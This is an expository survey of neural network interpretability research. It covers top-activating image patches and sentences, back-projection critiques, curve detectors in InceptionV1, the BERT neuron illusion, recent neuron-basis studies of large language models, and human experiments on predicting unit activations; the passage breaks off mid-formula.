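A few components may reproduce a model's behaviour only on inputs like those used to find them. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on strings of nested brackets, with 20 types of bracket and up to ten levels of nesting. To predict a closing bracket, the model has to find the most recent unmatched opening bracket.

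The researchers simplified the vectors that determine where the second layer's attention goes. They applied singular value decomposition, which resembles PCA without the centring step, to vectors from 1,000 training strings, then ran the model with only the leading dimensions. With four dimensions, it made nearly the same predictions as the original on strings whose pattern of opening and closing brackets had appeared in training. On new patterns, the original was still almost perfect but the simplified version often disagreed with it, so someone who studied only the four dimensions would have underestimated what the model could do.

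A different simplification, which forced each position to attend only to its highest-scoring bracket, had the opposite problem. The simplified model behaved like the original except on strings nested more deeply than those in training. On these, the original was about 75% accurate and the simplified model did slightly better, so studying the simplified model would have hidden some of the original's failures.

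PCA and singular value decomposition choose directions by how much the vectors vary in a particular sample. A direction along which they hardly vary may matter a great deal on other inputs. In the example with four vectors, discarding the second component loses only 10% of the variance, but it puts (11, 19) and (9, 21) at the same point. If new inputs differed mainly along that direction, the one-dimensional plot would miss most of the difference.

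Friedman and colleagues found similar gaps in larger models trained to predict the next character of Java code, when they tested the models on deeper nesting and on other programming languages. The gaps varied with the type of prediction. The researchers suggest that the gaps are larger where the model must use one particular feature precisely, as in matching brackets, and smaller where many nearby clues support the same answer.

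## The image patches that most excite a convolutional unit

PCA and t-SNE plots show how whole activation vectors relate, but each coordinate usually combines many units. To find out what a single unit responds to, researchers most often look at its top-activating examples, which for a convolutional unit are patches of photographs.

### Finding the patches

A researcher first picks a channel, whose units all apply the same filter to different parts of the image. The researcher then runs a large pool of images through the network, records the channel's value at every position, and sorts the values from highest to lowest. A channel of 13 by 13 units and a pool of 50,000 images give about 8.5 million values.

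Neighbouring units receive nearly the same pixels, so a single clock face could fill the first ten places on the list. To prevent this, the researcher either keeps only the highest value from each image or discards any patch that overlaps too much with a higher-ranked one. A common measure of overlap is intersection over union, the area two patches share divided by the area they cover together. If one 100-by-100-pixel patch lies 20 pixels to the right of another, they share 8,000 pixels and together cover 12,000, so their intersection over union is 0.67. Finally, the researcher crops each remaining image to the unit's receptive field.

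In *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation* (2013), Girshick, Donahue and colleagues applied a version of this procedure to R-CNN, which locates and labels objects in photographs. R-CNN picks out about 2,000 regions of a photograph that might contain an object, stretches or squeezes each to 227 by 227 pixels and runs it through a version of AlexNet. The researchers looked at the fifth convolutional layer after max pooling, which keeps only the highest value in each small neighbourhood. This layer has 256 channels of 6 by 6 units. They treated a unit as if it were an object detector, used its activation to rank about 10 million regions from photographs not used in training, removed overlapping regions and displayed the top 16.

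The six units in the main display responded to:

- people
- dog faces and arrays of dots
- red blobs
- text
- triangular structures with windows
- shiny reflections

Girshick and colleagues showed separate regions rather than an average image so that the different kinds of input that excite a unit would remain visible. Averaging dog faces with dot arrays, for example, would have produced a blurred image in which neither could be recognised.

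The patches don't show why one unit responds to both. A dog's eyes and nose are three dark spots on a lighter background, so the unit may detect a single pattern that occurs in both kinds of image. Or it could be polysemantic, like a unit in the classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020, *Zoom In*). Images generated to excite that unit showed eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, rather than something that cats and cars share.

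Cropping to the receptive field does little to narrow down what excites a unit in a layer this deep, because the field is 195 by 195 pixels, or 74% of the input's area. It is much smaller only near the edges, where part of the square falls outside the image. A corner unit depends on about 131 by 131 pixels, a third of the input.

The researchers chose the six units to be representative, but these are only 2% of the layer's channels. *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (2014) reports a fuller count, based on images in which people had marked the objects. In a network trained on ImageNet, 15 of the 256 channels in this layer detected dogs, and several more detected parts of dogs. In a network trained to recognise scenes, 115 channels in the same layer didn't detect objects. Dog patches therefore don't show that a unit is the layer's only dog detector, and a display of clear object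 detectors may not be typical of the layer.

### Grass behind the objects

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, published similar displays for a classifier closely modelled on AlexNet. They randomly selected channels from layers 2 to 5 and showed each channel's nine highest activations on ImageNet's validation photographs. Channels in layer 2 responded to corners and to edges between colours, and those in layer 3 to textures such as mesh. Layer 4 had channels for dog faces and birds' legs, and layer 5 had channels for whole objects, such as keyboards, in many poses.

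The nine patches for one channel in layer 5 seemed to have little in common. Next to each patch, the researchers placed a back-projection, a picture meant to show which parts of the patch caused the activation. The back-projections showed grass in the background, not the objects in front of it.

People tend to look at the object first. Photographers usually place it near the centre and in focus, and ImageNet's labels name it. Here the objects were so different that a viewer would suspect the unit was responding to something else. If all nine patches had shown dogs on lawns, the viewer would have had no reason to doubt that it was responding to the dogs. An activation is a single number for the whole receptive field, so it doesn't show which pixels produced it.

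To make a back-projection, Zeiler and Fergus ran the photograph through the network and recorded which position had the highest value in each max-pooling neighbourhood. They then set every activation in the chosen layer to zero except the one they wanted to explain, and worked backwards. At each layer, they returned the values to the recorded positions, replaced negative values with zero and applied the layer's filters in reverse. Repeating this down to the first layer produced an image. As a check, they covered parts of three photographs with a grey square. The measured channel's activity dropped when the square hid the structure shown in its back-projection.

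Back-projections from AlexNet's second layer contained artefacts, which the researchers traced to the large steps between filter positions in the first layer. Smaller filters and smaller steps removed the artefacts and improved classification.

### Doubts about back-projections

The recorded positions come from the photograph, so a back-projection depends on both the photograph and the channel. *Striving for Simplicity* (2014) therefore concludes that a back-projection does not directly show what the network has learned.

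Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, raise a more serious objection. It concerns the step that replaces negative values with zero. Let y be the value that enters this step when the network processes the photograph, and let R be the signal that arrives from the layer above on the way back. A gradient, which measures how a small change in the input would alter the activation, passes on

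R if y > 0, and 0 otherwise

whereas the back-projection passes on

R if R > 0, and 0 otherwise

If y is −2 and R is 3, the unit was inactive, so a small change to y would have had no effect. The gradient is 0, but the back-projection passes on 3.

Nie and colleagues proved that a related method, guided backpropagation, approximately reproduces the input image in a simple network with random weights, provided that the network has enough filters. Max pooling makes Zeiler and Fergus's method behave similarly. Since a random network has learned nothing, a clear, recognisable picture is not evidence of what a network has learned. Nie and colleagues also tested a trained classifier, VGG-16, on a photograph of a tabby cat. The back-projection hardly changed when they started from the score for a different class, although a map based on the gradient changed a lot.

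These results weaken the evidence for the grass channel but don't refute it. The test with the cat started from class scores rather than a channel in a middle layer. And if the back-projections had just copied the photographs, they would have shown the objects as well as the grass. A direct test would be to put the same objects on sand and other objects on grass, and measure the channel's activation each time. Changing the colour of the grass would show whether the channel responds to grass or just to green areas, which a back-projection can't show.

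### Activations below the top

One of R-CNN's displays shows 16 regions, or 0.00016% of those searched. In *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations*, O'Mahony, Nikolov and O'Sullivan (2024) give an example of a bias that could not be seen in the top images but could be seen in images that activated the unit less strongly.

The researchers trained a small convolutional network to classify white shapes on a black background as squares, ovals or hearts. In the training images, squares tended to be on the left, ovals in the middle and hearts on the right. This pattern held for about 60% of the images in the version they examined most closely. They then ranked images by how strongly each activated the output unit for "square". This unit is not convolutional, but ranking works the same way for any unit.

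The top six images were all large squares, and they were not concentrated on the left. The researchers also drew six images at random from those with activations near zero, where the unit's output changes from negative to positive. Three showed other shapes on the left, one showed a square on the left, and two showed squares elsewhere. Position therefore seemed to matter when the evidence from shape was weak, but images that were unmistakably square activated the unit most.

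Six images are not much evidence. If a third of all images had the shape on the left, at least four of six would have it there by chance about 10% of the time. But the researchers had built the bias into the training data. They also found signs of it in the layer before the output, where images with shapes in similar positions had somewhat similar activation vectors. The bias hadn't reduced the network's accuracy on images without the pattern, so an accuracy test would not have revealed it either.

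O'Mahony and colleagues then used images with activations near zero to correct such biases. In two standard image collections with known misleading correlations, these images included many that were wrongly labelled and many that did not fit the correlations. Retraining the classifier on examples selected from these images made it rely less on the correlations.

### Units that respond to an absence

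Top patches show what raises a unit's activation but not what lowers it. *What is Missing?* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues, 2026) defines a unit as encoding the absence of a concept if adding the concept to the input lowers the unit's activation.

A negative weight is enough to produce this effect. Suppose a unit's activation is

max(0, 2b − 3l)

where b measures how strongly the previous layer detects features of Border Collies, and l does the same for Leonbergers, another breed of dog. A patch with b = 4 and l = 0 gives an activation of 8. If l rises to 2, the activation falls to 2. The top patches will all show Border Collies without any Leonberger features, and they would look much the same if the unit ignored Leonbergers completely.

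The researchers' remedy is to also look at the least-activating patches, ranking them by the unit's value before negative numbers become zero. In the example, a Leonberger alone (b = 0, l = 2) gives −6 and an empty sky gives 0, but the final activation is 0 for both.

They tested the idea on three ImageNet classifiers. For each channel or unit in the last layer before classification, they took the 100 images that activated it most, pasted a 48-by-48-pixel patch into a random corner of each, and measured the average activation.

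| Classifier | No patch | Random patch | Most activating patch | Least activating patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 2.98 | 2.68 | 3.88 | 0.94 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| ViT-B/16 | −0.14 | −0.18 | −0.17 | −0.24 |

In VGG19, the least-activating patches reduced the average by 68%, compared with 10% for random patches. In ResNet-50, the reductions were 83% and 11%. The result is less clear for ViT-B/16, a transformer image classifier, because its average was negative from the start and even the most activating patches lowered it.

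Some reduction was to be expected, because the researchers had selected the patches for their low activations. But most of the original image remained, so in the two convolutional networks the patches must have counteracted what the channel responds to.

The definition is broad, because almost any unit with negative weights encodes the absence of something. Knowing what the suppressing patches have in common is more informative. Hesse and colleagues examined ResNet-50 channels that were important for particular classes and, judging by eye, often found that the suppressing patches came from closely related classes. One channel was most active on Border Collies and least active on Leonbergers, which would help a classifier tell similar breeds apart.

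Overlooking absences can have practical consequences. In another experiment, the researchers trained a classifier on photographs of skin lesions in which every benign lesion, and no malignant one, had a coloured patch beside it. They used a standard correction to stop the classifier from treating the patch as a sign of a benign lesion, but the classifier still treated the absence of a patch as a sign of malignancy. It recognised 88% of malignant lesions without a patch but only 17% of those with one. Correcting for the absence as well raised the 17% to 43%.

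### Curve detectors in InceptionV1

In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) used much more than top patches to study ten channels, which they call neurons, in an early layer of InceptionV1. The ten seemed to respond to curves, each at a different orientation. The researchers concentrated on one, channel 379 of the layer they call 3b.

Many of the images that most excited this channel were of clocks, so a researcher who saw only these might have called it a clock detector. Cammarata and colleagues therefore sampled images at random from the channel's whole range of activations, including the negative values that the network then sets to zero. The strongest activations came from curves at one orientation, and weaker ones from curves that were too flat, slightly tilted or otherwise imperfect. Images with values near zero mostly had straight lines or no arcs. The most negative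 values came from curves turned more than 45° from the preferred orientation.

Cammarata then sorted over 800 images by hand, without seeing their activations, into clear curves, imperfect curves, opposing curves and images without curves. The groups corresponded closely to different ranges of activation. But the channel's activation was above zero in only 11% of cases, and usually only slightly. Strong activations were so rare that images without curves made up a large share of the cases where the channel activated at all.

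To take both frequency and strength into account, the researchers calculated how much each range of activations contributes to the channel's average:

contribution = typical activation in the range × share of cases in the range

When activations are weighted by how often they occur, an activation of 10 in 10% of cases counts as much as one of 500 in 0.2% of cases. By this measure, clear and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the total. The researchers attribute the rest to labelling errors and to noisy images that set off the channel by mistake. They traced the activations back to the previous layer and found faint curves in many of the images labelled as having none, which supports this explanation. Still, 45% is a large remainder, and one of the researchers did all the labelling. These figures alone would also fit a weak second function.

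Photographs of curves differ in many ways besides the curve, so the researchers drew their own curves. Simple drawings of arcs raised the channel's activation up to 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs, which would be surprising if the channel detected clocks. The response depended mainly on the arc's orientation, and colour made little difference. Sharp corners excited the channel less, but its response grew as the researchers rounded them. When they rotated photographs, one channel's response faded as the channel for the next orientation began to respond. One weakness was that barely visible changes to the drawings could shift the activation by several standard deviations.

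The weights provide a different kind of evidence because they show how the network computes the activation. Olah and colleagues found that each curve detector has positive weights from simpler curve detectors with similar orientations in earlier layers, arranged along the path of the curve. It has negative weights from simpler curve detectors with opposing orientations, so it also encodes an absence in Hesse and colleagues' sense. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) tests this account with curve detectors whose weights were set by hand. The responses of these detectors to drawn curves were close to those of the trained channels.

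The researchers also adjusted the pixels of an image to make a channel as active as possible, and always got curves. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) showed in *Don't trust your eyes* that networks can be built to make such images misleading, but here the images are consistent with the photographs, the drawings and the weights. Olah and colleagues accept that the channels may occasionally respond to something else, but argue that these responses must be rare or weak.

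Drawings can be misleading too. In the next layer, channel 406 responded to drawings of upward-facing curves and also, for no obvious reason, to curves at two other angles. Photographs showed that the channel was detecting the tops of cups and pans seen at an angle, which explained the pattern.

Cammarata and colleagues expected the study to take a week, but it took months. They report that they understood the basics of the curve detectors at first glance. Most of the extra work on these channels served to rule out other explanations.

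### Missing orientations

The ten channels left two large gaps in the range of orientations they covered. Cammarata and colleagues partly explained these gaps by "double curve" channels, which respond to two very different orientations.

Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the network's early layers and tested the SAE features on similar drawings of curves. Some features closely matched the known channels, while others responded to orientations between those the known channels detect. Searching the top patches of every channel would not have revealed these detectors, because each one is a direction that combines several channels. To examine the SAE features, Gorton sampled images from ten equal intervals between zero and each feature's highest activation instead of relying on top patches.

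One double curve channel split mainly into three SAE features, two for single curves and one for the double curve. Gorton suspected that the double curve feature was an SAE error, and trained two more SAEs with a larger λ, which penalises large coefficients more heavily. The double curve feature became weaker and the single curve features stronger. This fits the idea that the channel helps to represent two separate curves through superposition.

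The paper presents selected examples and doesn't test whether later layers use the new features. Layer 3b is also divided into branches, groups of channels with different filter sizes, and the first autoencoder for the layer covered only one of them, on the assumption that each feature would stay within a single branch. When Gorton later trained an autoencoder on the whole layer, many features seemed to be spread across several branches. Even the feature most concentrated in the original branch had only about 80% of its positive weight there.

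## BERT neuron 221, whose top sentences change with the dataset

The top-activating examples for a unit in a language model are pieces of text. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) collected such examples from four datasets and found that the same unit could seem to have a different meaning in each.

The main example is neuron 221. Among questions from the website Quora, the ones that activated it most were about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears. Its top Wikipedia sentences began with a date and reported an event, such as an RAF pilot ramming a German bomber in 1940. Its top sentences from novels described people taking things out of pockets and briefcases. Someone who looked only at the Quora questions might have called the neuron a detector of song titles.

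BERT puts a marker token at the start of every text, and the researchers used this token's hidden state after the final layer as the activation vector of the whole sentence. They called each of its 768 coordinates a neuron, whereas most later studies use the word for the entries of the middle list inside an MLP.

### Patterns in the top ten sentences

The four datasets held 624,712 sentences in total: 164,246 Quora questions, 58,645 Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, 203,736 other pieces of Wikipedia text and 198,085 sentences from novels. The researchers picked neurons at random and, for each one, took the ten sentences in a dataset that activated it most. Two annotators then looked for a pattern, which could be a topic, a phrase or a feature such as length.

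People can find something in common among almost any ten sentences, so the researchers added two controls: ten sentences drawn at random, and the top ten sentences for a random direction, which is a weighted combination of all 768 coordinates with random weights. The annotators knew which dataset the sentences came from, but not whether they were top-activating or random.

| Source of the ten sentences | Number annotated | Both annotators found a pattern | Only one did | Neither did |
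|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% | 12% |
| Random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% | 0% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% | 48% |

Annotators rarely agreed on a pattern in random sentences, so their imagination can't explain the patterns in the first row. The patterns for neurons covered an average of 6.8 out of ten sentences, compared with 5.1 for the random sets in which annotators saw any pattern.

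But the patterns changed with the dataset. Bolukbasi and colleagues counted an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four datasets, whereas a neuron with a single meaning should have one. This average comes from a small sample of 25 neuron results, with five to eight from each dataset. An informal look at layers 2 and 7 suggested that the same thing happens in these earlier layers.

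### Random directions as a control

Comparing units with random directions is an older idea from image classification. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues did this in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) and found that the top-activating images for a random direction seemed to have as much in common as those for a single unit. Until then, researchers had often taken coherent top images as evidence that a network stores concepts in individual units. If the top images for an arbitrary mixture of units are equally coherent, their coherence is not evidence that single units are special.

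Annotators agreed on a pattern for 80% of BERT neurons and 82% of random directions. With so few cases, the true rates could differ by about 20 percentage points either way, but these results don't suggest that neurons are easier to interpret than random directions. We should expect this, because these neurons are coordinates of the hidden state, and the network's computation doesn't single those coordinates out.

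### Why each dataset has its own pattern

Bolukbasi and colleagues give three causes. The first is that the datasets occupy different regions of the activation space. A linear classifier could predict with high accuracy which dataset a sentence came from, and the datasets formed separate groups on a UMAP plot.

Merging the datasets would not have solved the problem. The researchers compared each neuron's ten highest activations in one dataset with its ten highest in another, and the two ranges overlapped in only 38% of cases. In the other 62%, all ten sentences from one dataset rank above all ten from the other, so the top ten of the merged collection would come from a single dataset.

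The second cause is that sentences with similar activation vectors tend to be about similar things, which can produce a clear pattern in each dataset. For example, suppose that activation vectors have only two coordinates and that each dataset consists of three tight clusters of sentences, each on one topic.

| Cluster | Dataset | Position | Projection onto (1, 0) | Projection onto (0.6, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
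| Songs | Quora | (4, 10) | 4 | 10.4 |
| Maths | Quora | (1, 13) | 1 | 11.0 |
| Jobs | Quora | (−3, 10) | −3 | 6.2 |
| Dated events | Wikipedia | (4, −10) | 4 | −5.6 |
| Villages | Wikipedia | (1, −7) | 1 | −5.0 |
| Animals | Wikipedia | (−3, −11) | −3 | −10.6 |

Suppose the neuron is the first coordinate, the direction (1, 0). Its top Quora sentences are all about songs, and its top Wikipedia sentences all report dated events. Both clusters have an activation of 4, although they are 20 units apart. The maths questions are only 4.2 units from the songs but have an activation of 1. Some cluster will lie furthest along any direction we choose. For example, the direction (0.6, 0.8) picks out maths questions and villages instead, and these look just as coherent.

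To describe what a direction can and can't represent, Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguish three kinds of concept:

- A global concept has a direction along which it becomes more common from any starting point. If maths is a global concept, moving any sentence's vector in that direction leads to a region with more sentences about maths.
- A dataset-level concept also has a direction, but the direction works only in the region that one dataset occupies.
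- A local concept has no direction. Sentences about it lie close together, but no straight path leads to more and more of them.

In the example, songs become more common towards the right only among the Quora questions, so they are at most a dataset-level concept. A cluster surrounded by other topics would be a local concept.

The researchers tested whether local similarity explains the patterns annotators see. For each set of top sentences, they measured how similar the sentences were to one another and how similar each was to its own nearest neighbours in the dataset, then calculated how much the two distributions overlapped. The overlap averaged 0.026 for meaningful sets and 0.010 for meaningless ones, so annotators tended to see a pattern when the top sentences resembled close neighbours. A global concept could also make the top sentences similar, but it can't explain why a neuron's pattern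 changes from one dataset to the next.

A few unusual sentences also appeared on many neurons' top-ten lists. The 1% of Quora questions furthest from the rest filled 48% of the places on these lists, and one question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was on the lists of 56 neurons. Unlike the hubs in nearest-neighbour lists, these sentences lie far from the mean of the data, so their projections onto many directions are large. The illusion persisted when the researchers left out the most distant 10% of sentences, so these sentences are not the main explanation for it.

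The third cause is annotator error. One annotator found 0.56 patterns per set and another found 1.6, so some patterns probably reflect the annotator more than the sentences.

### Word trends across the four datasets

Top-ten lists use a tiny part of the data. Bolukbasi and colleagues also sorted all the sentences in each dataset by a neuron's activation, divided them into five equal groups and counted how often a given word occurred in each group. They did this for every neuron and each of 915 words. Within a single dataset, the counts rose or fell steadily across all five groups in 23–30% of cases, compared with the 2/5! = 1.7% expected by chance.

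Most of these trends did not hold in the other datasets. The counts rose in all four datasets in 0.8% of cases and fell in all four in another 0.8%. If the trends in the four datasets were unrelated, only about 0.06% of cases would show the same trend in all four, given the rates in each dataset. BERT's hidden state therefore has some global directions. Many of the most widespread trends involved quotation marks and common words such as "can" and "is".

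Reading the top sentences is a poor way to find such directions. A sentence has many properties, so the top ten may share one that is unrelated to the direction. A direction may also combine ten global concepts, so the top ten could include one sentence for each and seem to have no pattern.

### Neurons inside the MLP

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, lists the BERT result among the reasons researchers moved from neurons to SAE features and other learned directions. But the BERT result concerned coordinates of the hidden state. Several studies in 2026 returned to the neurons inside the MLP, which are more likely to have meanings of their own.

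Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, tested how many of these neurons Llama 3.1 8B needs to make a verb agree with its subject. After "The athlete that the managers like", for example, the model should prefer "does" to "do". The researchers estimated each neuron's effect on the difference between the two verbs' scores and selected the neurons with the largest effects, which they call a circuit. They then set all the other neurons to their average activations and calculated

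faithfulness = (m_circuit − m_none) / (m_model − m_none)

where m is the average difference in score between the right and wrong verb forms, for the circuit alone, for the model with everything in the comparison set to its average, and for the intact model. A value of 1 means that the circuit does as well as the whole model.

About 200 neurons were enough for a value close to 1, and ablating them removed nearly all of the model's preference for the right verb. SAE features did no better. In an earlier comparison that estimated effects differently, the researchers needed about 100 times as many units when they used the coordinates of the MLP's output. They suggest that the nonlinear function explains the difference, because it acts on each neuron separately but not on each output coordinate.

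This is causal evidence that the two kinds of "neuron" should be treated differently, and that the BERT result may not apply to the kind inside the MLP. It does not show that each neuron has one meaning, because the test sentences followed four simple templates. A neuron that helps with verb agreement in those sentences could do something unrelated in a recipe or a computer program.

### One main job for each sign

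Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), addresses the question of meaning directly. Cammarata, the first author of the curve detector study, now works at the interpretability company Goodfire and examined the open model Qwen3-32B. In models of this type, a neuron's activation is the product of two numbers:

a = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)

where x is the vector that enters the MLP, g and u are the neuron's two lists of incoming weights, and SiLU is a smooth function that keeps large positive values and pushes negative ones towards zero. The second factor can be negative, so the neuron can have strong activations of either sign. Cammarata counts the positive and negative sides, or poles, separately. From preliminary audits, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job and about 7% have two related jobs, while 2–4% are not yet understood.

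If 90% of poles have one main job and the two poles of a neuron are independent, both poles will have one main job in only 0.9² = 81% of neurons, and those two jobs could still be unrelated.

The estimate also depends on what counts as one meaning. One neuron responds most strongly to the Titanic and more weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. During training, another first detected "iy", then "diy" and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata calls this process recursive generalisation and regards the additions as related offshoots, but a stricter judge might count them as separate meanings. Cammarata acknowledges that the percentage changes with the thresholds and advises against relying on it too heavily.

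Cammarata has also changed position on the InceptionV1 unit that responds to both cats and cars, long a standard example of a polysemantic unit. According to the news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Cammarata now thinks the unit detects a V shape found in both. The report also includes objections from Chris Potts of Stanford University, who considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, who thinks researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of leading models.

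A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), provides more systematic evidence from another model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The researchers had AI agents write a short description of each neuron they studied, then tested the descriptions. Given a description, a judge model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This is a fairly easy test, since random text will usually be on a different subject. In a harder test, new text written from the descriptions activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens, so the descriptions did not merely summarise one dataset's quirks. But activating a neuron strongly doesn't rule out a second, unrelated trigger, and the researchers accept that some neurons are polysemantic.

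The choice of texts matters for these studies, as it did for BERT. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks which texts Goodfire's conclusions rest on and proposes tests with nonsense, patterns the model has to learn from the prompt, and prompts designed to bypass its safety training. People most need explanations for unusual inputs, because models are most likely to behave unexpectedly on them, and explanations that hold only for ordinary text would be least reliable there.

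The network itself can also narrow the range of texts. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs, called experts, so an expert's neurons process only some of the tokens. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reports that such neurons look unusually selective only on the tokens that the router sends them. In two mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked almost as selective when a clustering algorithm sorted the tokens instead. Much of the apparent selectivity in those models thus came from the sorting, although inneratom-ai has not run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues used.

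The same post measures how many neurons a model needs for each token. In the Gemma 3 family, the smallest model needed about 14,000 neurons per token to keep the rise in prediction error below 2.9%, and the largest needed 286,000. A complete explanation of a large model's behaviour may therefore involve a huge number of neurons, even if each has one clear function. These measurements don't test Cammarata's 90% estimate, which inneratom-ai plans to study separately.

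### What a neuron adds to the hidden state

All the top-activating examples so far describe a neuron by its inputs. A neuron inside an MLP also has a fixed effect on the hidden state, as Shone and Dunlap explain in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026). Whenever it is active, it adds

a × w

where a is its activation and w is its own column of the output matrix, W₂ in the standard form of an MLP. The activation changes with the text, but w stays the same for every dataset. Activations of opposite sign push the hidden state in opposite directions, which is a good reason to study them separately.

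Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that is active in a prompt about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and in one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The prompts seem unrelated, and an automated description of the neuron's inputs doesn't include the name "John". But in both cases the neuron makes the model more likely to produce "John". A researcher who looked only at the inputs could easily have called the neuron polysemantic.

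Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Each case is one neuron on one input, so a neuron that added one concept in one text and an unrelated concept in another would not count toward that 1%. The result therefore doesn't mean that 99% of neurons have a single meaning. Even if a neuron's output is fixed, a researcher can't tell from it which texts will activate the neuron, and that part of the description could still change with the dataset.

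Their second study tests whether such descriptions are useful. The researchers chose neurons by their top-activating passages, automated descriptions and effects on the output, then used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than a keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

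## Whether people can learn what a unit does from its top images

Researchers who interpret a unit from its top-activating images usually judge for themselves whether they have understood it. A stricter test is whether someone who has seen those images can predict how strongly the unit will respond to new ones. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) reports the first such experiments on the middle layers of a network.

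### A choice between two photographs

The experiments used InceptionV1, the network with the curve detectors. Borowski and colleagues tested whole channels and defined a channel's activation as its average over all positions in the image. In the main version of the task, a participant saw nine reference images that strongly activated a channel and nine that activated it least. Two new photographs, one from each end of the channel's range, appeared between the two groups. The participant had to choose which new photograph activated the channel more, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

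The reference images were either photographs or synthetic images, which the researchers made by adjusting pixels to maximize or minimize the channel's activation. There was good reason to expect the synthetic images to work better, because photographs that activate a feather detector also show beaks, claws and sky, whereas a synthetic image should contain only what raises the activation.

Ten people familiar with convolutional networks took part in the first experiment, which covered 45 channels. They chose correctly in 92% of trials with photographs as references and 82% with synthetic images. Without references, they were close to chance. In a second experiment, 23 participants reached 73% accuracy with a single strongly activating photograph and 64% with a single synthetic image. With nine images, accuracy was 91% for photographs and 72% for synthetic images. People with no knowledge of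 neural networks did about as well as experts.

Borowski and colleagues designed the task to find the best performance people could achieve, so they took the two new photographs from the extremes. With nine references of each kind, the strongly activating photograph was always among the top 110 of 50,000, and the other was among the bottom 20. Even so, the researchers were often surprised that participants had found the right answer, and couldn't explain how they had done it.

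### Predicting the effect of a hidden patch

A participant can choose correctly between two photographs without knowing which of their differences matters to the channel. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) therefore made both options from the same photograph, which strongly activated a channel of InceptionV1. In each of two copies, they covered a square 90 pixels wide (40% of the image's width). They placed the square where it reduced the activation most in one copy, and where the activation stayed highest in the other. Participants had to pick the copy with the higher activation.

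If a channel detects dogs' heads, covering the head in an image should change its activation more than covering the lawn. The researchers consider being able to predict the effect of such a change central to causal understanding. They tested 18 channels with 50 online participants in each of five conditions.

| Reference images | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Synthetic images, photographs or a mixture | 66–68% |
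| Photographs blurred except for the most important region | 66–68% |

Reference images improved accuracy by only 6–8 percentage points, and synthetic images had no clear advantage over photographs. Two of the researchers did the task and scored just 1–6 points higher than the online participants, so lack of effort or experience doesn't explain the result.

Without references, people were right 60% of the time by guessing which parts of a photograph matter. Always choosing the copy that left the main object visible would have been right 63% of the time, as would always choosing the copy in which the square covered the plainer area. The top images added little to these rules, although they had been very helpful for choosing between two photographs. People seem to learn from them what kind of photograph activates a channel more than which part of the photograph does.

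The squares had a fixed size and shape, so they could hide several things at once or only part of what activated the channel. Participants tended to do better when the two copies differed more in activation, so some of the errors came from trials where both copies activated the channel to a similar degree.

### Nine models and a harder test

Larger networks might be easier to interpret, because they have more units and less need to represent several concepts with each one. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested this by giving people the same choice between two photographs for units from nine image classifiers. The smallest, GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1), has 6.8 million weights, and the largest has 89 million. Some had trained on about a million images and others on 400 million. The researchers collected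 more than 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed quality checks.

With photographs as references, people were right about 80% of the time for every model. None of the newer models was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, which was almost ten years old. The models classified ImageNet photographs with accuracies from about 60% to 85%, but accuracy was unrelated to how well people could predict the units' activations.

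The researchers then used a harder version of the task to test units from two of the models. They kept the same reference images but had participants compare less extreme photographs, starting with the 99th percentile of each unit's activations. A photograph at this level activates the unit more than 99% of the others do, but about 12,000 of the 1.2 million photographs in the collection still rank above it. Even this change reduced accuracy sharply, and with synthetic references it fell almost to chance. Accuracy fell further at the 95th and 85th percentiles. Units that had been easy in the original test were not reliably easy in the harder ones. A name based on a unit's top images may therefore be of little use for predicting which of two more ordinary photographs activates the unit more.

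Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the participants with a program that compares images. For each new photograph q, the program calculates

d(q) = average similarity to the strongly activating references − average similarity to the weakly activating ones

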